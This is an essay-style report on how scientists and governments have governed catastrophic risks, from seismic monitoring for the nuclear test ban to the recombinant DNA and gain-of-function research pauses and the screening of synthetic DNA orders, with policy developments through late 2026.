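In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which by this formula is about 19 kilotons. But the relation between magnitude and yield depends on the rock, and later measurements put the limit at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union accepted the limit in March 1960, though without a quota of inspections. It had therefore agreed to a much stricter rule for its own tests than the Americans realised.

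In the end the two sides disagreed over how many inspections to allow each year. By early 1963 the United States would accept 8 to 10 in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev would allow 2 or 3. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Fallout fell sharply, but over the next three decades countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

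Richards and Zavales conclude that doubts about seismology did much to prevent a complete ban. Better estimates would have weakened the case for inspections. But they also report that a complete ban would probably have lacked the votes in the Senate even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

They see another problem in how the US government used its experts. In early 1958 Bethe had chaired an American panel that estimated what a network could detect and also judged that the remaining risk was worth taking, though the panel included no diplomats or political scientists. Critics of a ban were quick to point out that the panel had answered a political question along with a technical one.

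### Pugwash and the black boxes

Other scientists met unofficially at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one in 1957. They came from both blocs and attended as individuals, so they could try out a proposal without committing their governments to it.

At the tenth conference, in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, later nicknamed black boxes, which could record inside the Soviet Union without foreign staff. The Soviet government took up the idea that autumn, suggested three sites, and said international personnel could help install the boxes. The Western powers refused to give up inspections in exchange, but the two sides swapped data on background vibration at possible sites. The United States might have settled for seven boxes, while the Soviet Union would accept only three. The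 talks ended in January 1963 without agreement.

Pugwash deserves credit for this proposal, which went from a private meeting to official negotiations within months. Pugwash's wider influence is debatable. The 1963 treaty contained no black boxes, and Richards and Zavales attribute the new flexibility on both sides to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet scientists also needed official permission to travel, so a Western sceptic could see their suggestions as Soviet policy in disguise. But their ties to the government probably also explain how the idea reached the Soviet leadership so quickly.

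In 1995 Pugwash and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics. The results of those efforts are hard to trace, because private conversations leave few records and politicians rarely say where they got an idea.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Government experts still met occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that they wanted a continuing group with a clear political mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976.

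The Group's mandate was limited to specifying a network of seismic stations, a way to transmit their data, and centres to process it, and did not include judging whether a test ban was desirable. The Group's members came from NATO countries, the Soviet bloc and non-aligned states such as India and Egypt.

The Group divided the data into two levels. Level I consisted of a few measurements of every signal a station detected, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II consisted mainly of full recordings, which stations would send only on request, for events of particular interest. The division was necessary in the 1970s because a telex line carried about 80 bits a second.

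The Group then tested the system in three large trials, mainly using natural earthquakes:

- **1984:** 37 countries sent Level I data over the world weather service's telecommunications network. Centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analysed the data and sent out lists of epicentres, as *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* describes.
- **1991:** Stations also sent full recordings, over faster links, and Canberra became a fourth centre.
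- **1995 to 2000:** A single international centre replaced the separate ones. It used about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones.

The last trial overlapped with the treaty negotiations, which ran from 1994 to 1996. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the negotiators were to take the Group's work into account. They evidently did, since the treaty's seismic network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations and one international data centre. The treaty adds three other networks, which detect underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive material.

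Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators drew heavily on the Group's results. The sources are hardly neutral, since Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary for all twenty years and Console was also a member. But the treaty closely matches the last trial, which supports their account.

### Why the technical work lasted

The Group held its ninth session in February 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union took part in the 1984 trial when there was no serious prospect of a test ban. Cooperation continued partly because it committed governments to very little, since a country could share its earthquake records without agreeing to stop testing.

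The Group's system also left each government to judge for itself whether another had cheated. The treaty keeps this arrangement. The international staff collect and process the data, and member states decide whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. In 1958, by contrast, the experts' conclusions immediately raised the question of how many foreign inspectors the Soviet Union would have to admit.

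The United States and the Soviet Union were both testing underground, and each also wanted to use seismology to find out what the other was doing. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year for improvements, and the US government spent on that scale. It also paid for a large array of seismometers in Norway. According to a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers later checked the array's recordings against American and Soviet test records and found that it had registered every test.

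The work was also scientifically valuable to the researchers. A network that the United States built to improve monitoring supplied evidence for plate tectonics. The Group's work also offered a well-defined problem and visible results, which appeal to researchers with an engineering mindset.

The Group's long life doesn't prove that it succeeded, because a committee that commits nobody to anything can meet for decades and may even help governments look busy while they avoid a decision. Treaty negotiations began nearly eighteen years after the Group was founded, and the end of the Cold War made them possible. The Group contributed a design that experts from both sides had already tested, which must have helped the negotiators finish in under three years.

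### A treaty not yet in force

The Geneva conference worked by consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them still have not. The holdouts include the United States, Russia and China (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Support is otherwise nearly universal. Tonga was the 179th state to ratify, according to a press release from the treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026).

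The monitoring system works even though the treaty is not in force. KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre, lists 307 of the planned 337 facilities as certified. According to CTBTO (2026), the system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests and can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That limit is a tenth of the 5 kilotons Penney hoped for. But on-site inspections, which divided the two sides in 1963, are unavailable until the treaty enters into force.

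In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had recorded two seismic events twelve seconds apart that day, but both were far too small for the system to identify as a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports no sign of a test in satellite images and concludes that, if the accusation is true, China must have used decoupling. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, also finds the seismic evidence inconclusive, but argues that Germany should take the possibility of a violation seriously.

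The argument of 1959 is still going on. If a cavity weakens the signal tenfold, as Berkner's panel estimated, a test of nearly 5 kilotons could stay below the system's limit. But building the cavity is difficult. In 1962 American researchers planned to spend $3.2 million on one for an explosion of only 100 tons, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a new American experiment meant to make such tests easier to spot.

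In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that nuclear states agree on voluntary checks at their test sites until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force. Campaigners suggested this in 2005, and some governments called it premature.

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty, and since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested openly. The treaty doesn't fully explain this decline, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. It has probably done more to discourage governments from resuming tests than to end testing in the first place, since they can expect others to detect all but the smallest tests. That restraint may not last, because both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025, and The Brussels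 Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

The effect on catastrophic risk is less direct. A country that cannot test will find it harder to develop new kinds of warhead, but the treaty does not require countries to give up the thousands of warheads they already have.

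## Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research: two pauses compared

Biologists have had to decide about their own experiments, whereas the seismologists in Geneva advised on explosions that other people set off. Twice, biologists have stopped work for fear of a disaster. In 1974 they paused some uses of recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. In 2012 influenza researchers paused some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The 1974 pause ended in an agreement that lasted for decades. The influenza researchers resumed work after a year without settling the dispute, and the US government later stopped funding such research twice.

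### The 1974 pause

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg, at Stanford University, was working on recombinant DNA that included genes from a tumour virus. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that this DNA could get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. He also organised a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973. By then, many of the people working with viruses were biochemists, who thought of them as chemical reagents and were not used to a microbiologist's precautions.

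By that summer Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. By then, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, other researchers were requesting plasmids for the type of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up.

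Berg's committee published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July. The eleven signatories asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, which might spread cancer-causing genes among the bacteria that people carry. The signatories asked only for care with other animal DNA. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, to set up an advisory committee. They called for an international meeting early the next year, so the pause had an expected end as well as a narrow scope.

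The signatories said their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. Cohen and Boyer, who had the clearest lead in the field, gave up some of it by signing. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium, which Sundaram says is true as far as anyone can know.

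### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, by invitation only. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. In the final session the participants debated each section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions.

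*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based on the principle that containment should match an experiment's estimated risk as closely as possible. It proposes four levels of containment.

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
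| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals, unless it makes something dangerous | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from warm-blooded animals, which may contain hidden viruses | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

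The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference advised against some experiments altogether for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They admitted that their first estimates of risk would be intuitive and expected to revise them.

The idea of biological containment did the most to let research resume. Researchers would work in sealed rooms and also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers thought such strains could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

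NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive in the outside environment. At EK3, researchers also had to test the bacteria by feeding them to animals. The Asilomar participants worried about volume because more bacteria would survive a larger escape. A dense culture has roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so about ten bacteria would survive if one millilitre of an EK2 strain escaped, and about 100,000 if ten litres did.

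The guidelines included a procedure for amending them, and NIH relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience and the dangers seemed minimal. Later versions have lasted for half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape" for low-risk research.

### Why the biologists complied

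Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, writes that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do recombinant DNA research in 1975. Newcomers also seem to have depended on the field's leaders, who had signed the letter, because they were writing to ask them for plasmids. A laboratory that paused was unlikely to lose a discovery to a rival, because its rivals had paused too.

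Scientists also had a financial reason to follow the guidelines, because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who broke the rules. The National Library of Medicine also attributes compliance to scientists' sense of professional obligation and their long experience of taking guidance from NIH committees.

Federal, state and local legislators also proposed legal controls during the 1970s, though Congress never passed any. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, began to consider its own rules just as NIH issued the guidelines. The council treated recombinant DNA as a local public health matter, which gave residents a say they had not had at Asilomar. The threat of legislation helps explain why scientists accepted the guidelines, but it probably explains less about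 the 1974 moratorium, because the Cambridge debate came two years later.

### Criticisms of Asilomar

The participants discussed how to do the research safely but not what it was for. They left biological weapons and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by Sundaram, called the outcome "a technical fix". Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, complained in the same year that the meeting had ignored the broader social and ethical implications, including the chance that this research would lead to genetic engineering of plants, animals and eventually people (reprinted in Inf'OGM, 2025).

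Leaving out weapons seemed reasonable at the time, because states had already agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention. It came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It later emerged that some states had violated the convention. But the narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since molecular biologists could decide in four days what sort of laboratory an experiment needed but would hardly have settled the ethics of altering human genes in that time.

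The public was largely absent. The non-scientists Sundaram lists are a few lawyers, one bioethicist, and journalists under an effective embargo. She asks whether the scientists were trying to forestall stricter regulation by being visibly proactive. Cohen and Boyer's technique was the subject of a patent application in 1974, so there was something to protect. This is hard to test, because responsible scientists and self-interested ones would have behaved much the same.

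Some biologists had the opposite complaint, that Asilomar had disrupted research over nothing. That is unfair to the people who signed the letter, who could not have known in 1974 whether the danger was real and asked for a short pause to find out. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on precautions, but much weaker evidence that their agreement can prevent a catastrophe. Although scientists took part and policy changed, the guidelines cannot have reduced the danger by much if it was always small.

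### The 2025 anniversary meeting

More than 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, including policymakers, social scientists, entrepreneurs, artists and a group of 60 younger researchers. Luis Campos, a historian and one of the organisers, told them that people remember the original conference as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

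This time the participants addressed much of what the 1975 meeting had left out. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, one group drafted a condemnation of biological weapons. Another discussed organisms released on purpose, such as the nitrogen-fixing bacteria that American farmers now use on millions of acres. Laboratory containment rules do little to control these organisms, so the group considered a parallel set of "environmental safety levels".

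The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that generates genetic sequences, left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had added the data back and posted the modified model online. The user needed nobody's cooperation to do this, whereas a newcomer to recombinant DNA research in 1974 needed plasmids from a few laboratories that had agreed to the pause.

The meeting ended without a joint statement. Over the next three months, participants wrote 27 "entreaties", each of which needed endorsement from at least 10% of attendees. NIH could turn the 1975 recommendations into rules because it received a single set with nearly unanimous support. Basing rules on 27 documents would be much harder, since up to 90% of attendees may not have endorsed a given one. Inviting more kinds of people seems to have made agreement harder, and it did not satisfy outside critics.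 In GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), campaigners, scientists and academics challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting.

### The influenza dispute

The second dispute began with the H5N1 ferret experiments of 2011. Supporters said such work could show which changes in wild viruses to watch for, while critics feared an accident or misuse of the published results. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the US government released new policies for such research in February 2013, the month after the pause ended.

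On gain-of-function research, scientists did not reach the kind of agreement they had reached on recombinant DNA at Asilomar. In July 2014 a group of critics that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens, pending an objective assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do this work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. The two groups disagreed about whether safer methods could answer the same questions and about how likely a pathogen was to escape, which the record of past accidents could not settle.

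That October, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It also asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The funding pause ended just over three years later, in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for research on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

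### From review to prohibition

Covid-19 revived the dispute, partly because the United States had funded studies in Wuhan, China, that manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the pandemic virus. In May 2024 the White House announced new rules. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) reports that the rules extended special review to more experiments, though fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier. Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the risky projects. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote of "substantial new burdens" on researchers and their institutions.

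These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a stricter policy and new rules for companies that make DNA to order. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought it was so vague that it could stop useful, fairly safe research. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

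Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension had already put 40 projects on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so these projects were very different from the pandemic influenza research that had started the dispute.

The United States Government (2026) finally published its policy on 20 July 2026. Earlier rules mostly required review of research on listed pathogens. The new policy bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and is meant to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. The outcomes include easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

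Under the policy, researchers must state in writing whether a project could fall into the banned category. If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess its risks and benefits, and a new national review body advises the funder, normally within 90 days. That body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers answered no. A researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

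The ban leaves room for judgment. Under a footnote to the definition, readers are to weigh a project's potential benefit for vaccines and treatments against the possible harm to society. A strict reviewer could therefore stop much ordinary research, while a lenient one could approve some of the experiments that the ban's supporters most want to stop. Lipsitch similarly said that the ways to implement the ban "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

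Others objected to the policy as a whole. Huxiu reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government intended it to discourage all infectious-disease research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease.

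The projects suspended in 2025 did not restart when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on 28 July, kept them on hold until the review body existed and NIH had set its own requirements. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for creating the body and 17 November for issuing guidance. By 28 July the suspension had lasted more than a year, twice as long as the whole pause of 1974 to 1975.

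### Who called each pause, and who paid for it

| Pause | Who called it | Who bore the cost | Did researchers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leaders of the field | The same leaders and their rivals | Many protested, but apparently all complied |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | Leading influenza researchers | The same researchers | On the pause, but not on what should follow |
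| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | The White House | Laboratories that needed federal grants for work on three kinds of virus | No, they were openly split |
| "Dangerous" gain-of-function research, from 2025 | The president | Federally funded laboratories, including many that study tuberculosis | No, and even some supporters found the terms vague |

Berg and his fellow signatories asked others to put off experiments that they were putting off themselves, which made their request more credible. In 2014 Lipsitch and his allies were largely asking other people to stop. This difference helps to explain why the virologists resisted and why the decision passed to the government. Lipsitch and his allies may still have been right, since the researchers with most to lose from a ban are poor judges of whether it is needed.

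The biologists of 1975 also had a technical solution that the virologists lacked. Researchers who wanted to copy a gene did not need the bacterium carrying it to survive outside the laboratory, so they lost little by switching to a weaker strain. In gain-of-function research, the dangerous property is often what scientists want to study. A virus that cannot spread is much safer, but they cannot use it to learn how a virus gains that ability. For some experiments, the only choice may be whether to do them at all, and a conference of specialists is unlikely to agree almost unanimously on that.

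The federal government issued new rules on dangerous pathogens in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026, but it is unclear whether the risk has fallen. The ban should reduce the number of dangerous experiments in federally funded laboratories, but it could also slow research on treatments or push some of the work elsewhere. The 2026 policy has severe penalties, but a company that never seeks federal money can ignore it. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded experiments, and for now it only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. The 1974 letter had no legal force, yet it seems to have stopped the experiments in every laboratory that could do them.

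## DNA synthesis: screening orders, from voluntary code to rule

The 2026 gain-of-function policy binds researchers who depend on federal money, but a company that makes DNA to order can check all its customers, whoever funds their research. Customers send a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and posts it to them. They can order short strands, called oligonucleotides, or whole genes. Some laboratories own benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on the spot.

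Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key point for stopping misuse, because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical genetic material. They think AI makes screening more urgent, since it can now help with nearly every step of developing a biological weapon.

### What companies check

Screening covers both the customer and the sequence. The company confirms who the customer is and looks for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. For years US guidance recommended a method called best match, which flags a piece of DNA if its closest match is a regulated organism.

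A trained reviewer then looks at the flagged order. Vaccine developers may have good reasons to order DNA from a dangerous virus, so a match doesn't prove bad intent. The reviewer can accept the order, ask for more information about the customer, or refuse it.

Deciding which sequences should count as dangerous is hard. Not every gene in a dangerous microbe helps it cause disease, and some harmful genes come from organisms that no government regulates. A 2010 US National Academies study found that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease.

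### How the consortium began

In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, called the work a warning about biological weapons. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how scientists and companies responded. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to screen orders, tested software that checked them against a database of dangerous agents. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that companies screen every order and that a clearing house investigate suspicious matches. At a conference in Berkeley in May 2006, some participants wanted to recommend that companies screen orders and report suspicious ones to the authorities, but the meeting did not vote on the proposal.

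A month later, a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a short fragment of the smallpox genome, designed to be as harmless as possible, for delivery to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible regulation. They disliked a law Congress had passed in 2004, which made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the smallpox vaccine too, and companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices. The consortium worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious customers, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

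By 2009 the industry was arguing over how thoroughly to screen orders. An association of German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would examine suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics pointed out that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and the two firms withdrew the plan within months.

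In November 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Their protocol closely resembled the German code, including in its use of human review. Public criticism seems to have raised the standard before any government had issued guidance.

IGSC members agree to screen every customer and every sequence, have an expert review any worrying match, keep records for eight years, and refuse and report suspicious orders. They supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to institutions that can show they do legitimate research. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen, but nobody is required to test it again.

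### Why scientists saw it as a model

Several of the scientists Nathan and Hyams interviewed pointed to the IGSC as a model to build on, though they knew it was largely voluntary and covered only about 80% of orders. One biologist who helped set it up had to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. He also complained that nobody else would govern his field, so for him the code filled a gap that governments had left. As late as 2020, no government required companies to screen orders.

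The companies also had a selfish reason to take part. Another interviewee thought that selling the DNA behind a deadly outbreak would ruin a company. Screening by the companies suits the engineering mindset, because the biologist and his colleagues could treat safety as a practical problem without having to persuade thousands of researchers to change their habits.

The industry was also small. In its founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the IGSC put its five members' share of world gene synthesis capacity at about 80%. Five companies can agree on a protocol much more easily than all their customers can. The small number of laboratories able to work with recombinant DNA helped in the same way in 1974.

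The 80% figure measured capacity in 2009, but Nathan and Hyams's interviewees applied it to orders. A later IGSC statement, which SynBioBeta published, gives the same figure for a larger membership. Both figures come from the consortium, and neither measures how well its members screen.

### Why 80% coverage is not 80% protection

Suppose companies screen 80% of orders. A dangerous buyer who chose a company at random would have an 80% chance of being checked. But a determined buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen, and if they find one, the screening elsewhere gives no protection against them. Screening still deters people who don't know which companies check, and it can catch careless buyers who aren't trying to avoid it.

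Companies pay for their own screening. Expert reviewers are expensive, and as the price of DNA has steadily fallen, their time has taken up a growing share of what customers pay. A company that skips the checks can charge less. If its DNA causes a disaster, the whole industry suffers, including the companies that paid for screening. Each company therefore has a stronger reason to want its competitors to screen than to do so itself.

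A rule that covers every company removes the price advantage of skipping the checks, which helps explain why an industry would ask for regulation. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a rule could favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones. They suggest a competitive market in screening services, so that small companies could buy the checks instead of building their own systems.

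Membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) doesn't guarantee good screening. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported a test in which 36 of 38 companies supplied DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies were IGSC members. The IGSC said that its members had screened correctly, and called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders were connected to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This objection has some force, since an order from a well-known laboratory is a poor test of how companies treat strangers. But Kane and Parker, who interviewed 18 companies that year, also found that screening methods varied, and blamed this on the lack of standard oversight.

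In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies will screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to companies that screen, about 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). The funder therefore also wants to keep bad actors uncertain about which companies might let an order through.

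### From guidance to a condition of funding

In December 2006, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the government tie research funding to using companies that screen orders. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because they could update it easily and wouldn't need to create a regulator.

The health department published the guidance in October 2010. Scientists helped to improve it at a meeting that January, where they criticised the draft for covering only DNA above a certain length. The final version recommended screening all orders of double-stranded DNA. The department declined requests to cover more organisms, partly because nobody had an objective way to choose them. In 2015, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute found that companies widely followed the guidance. They also noted that federally funded scientists made up a very large share of customers, so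 a condition on their funding would give companies a strong incentive to comply.

The White House adopted that idea in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which followed President Biden's order on AI. From 26 April 2025, the framework was due to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that declared they met its standards. President Trump withdrew Biden's order that January, and on 5 May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who disagreed about whether the health department's guidance, updated in 2023, still applied.

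In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for legislation to require screening. Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA companies also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The White House published its new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. The suppliers must:

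- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of a sequence, through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders to the authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

Benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. NIST will also test suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own statements. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, nearly 21 years after the advisory board recommended a funding condition.

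*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports three American experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford saw real progress in the move from voluntary screening to verification, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, though he expected it to give universities' biosafety officers a huge amount of extra work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the requirements for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. She considers screening necessary but would also put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks as well.

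The policy's biggest gap is privately funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Companies that serve both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that those with only privately funded customers have little reason to bear the cost.

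Only Congress can close the gap. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen, and the House has a bill of its own. NTI wants the two bills combined and passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

### What is in force

No binding global standard exists for screening DNA synthesis orders. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the checks on an order can therefore depend more on which company and country handle it than on its risk. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

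| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Funding condition | Recipients of federal life-science money and their suppliers | Published November 2026; full effect October 2027 |
| United States | Senate and House bills | All companies selling in the country, under the Senate bill | Not passed |
| California | 2022 law on university purchasing | California State University; a request to the University of California | In force |
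| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Companies and users | Voluntary |
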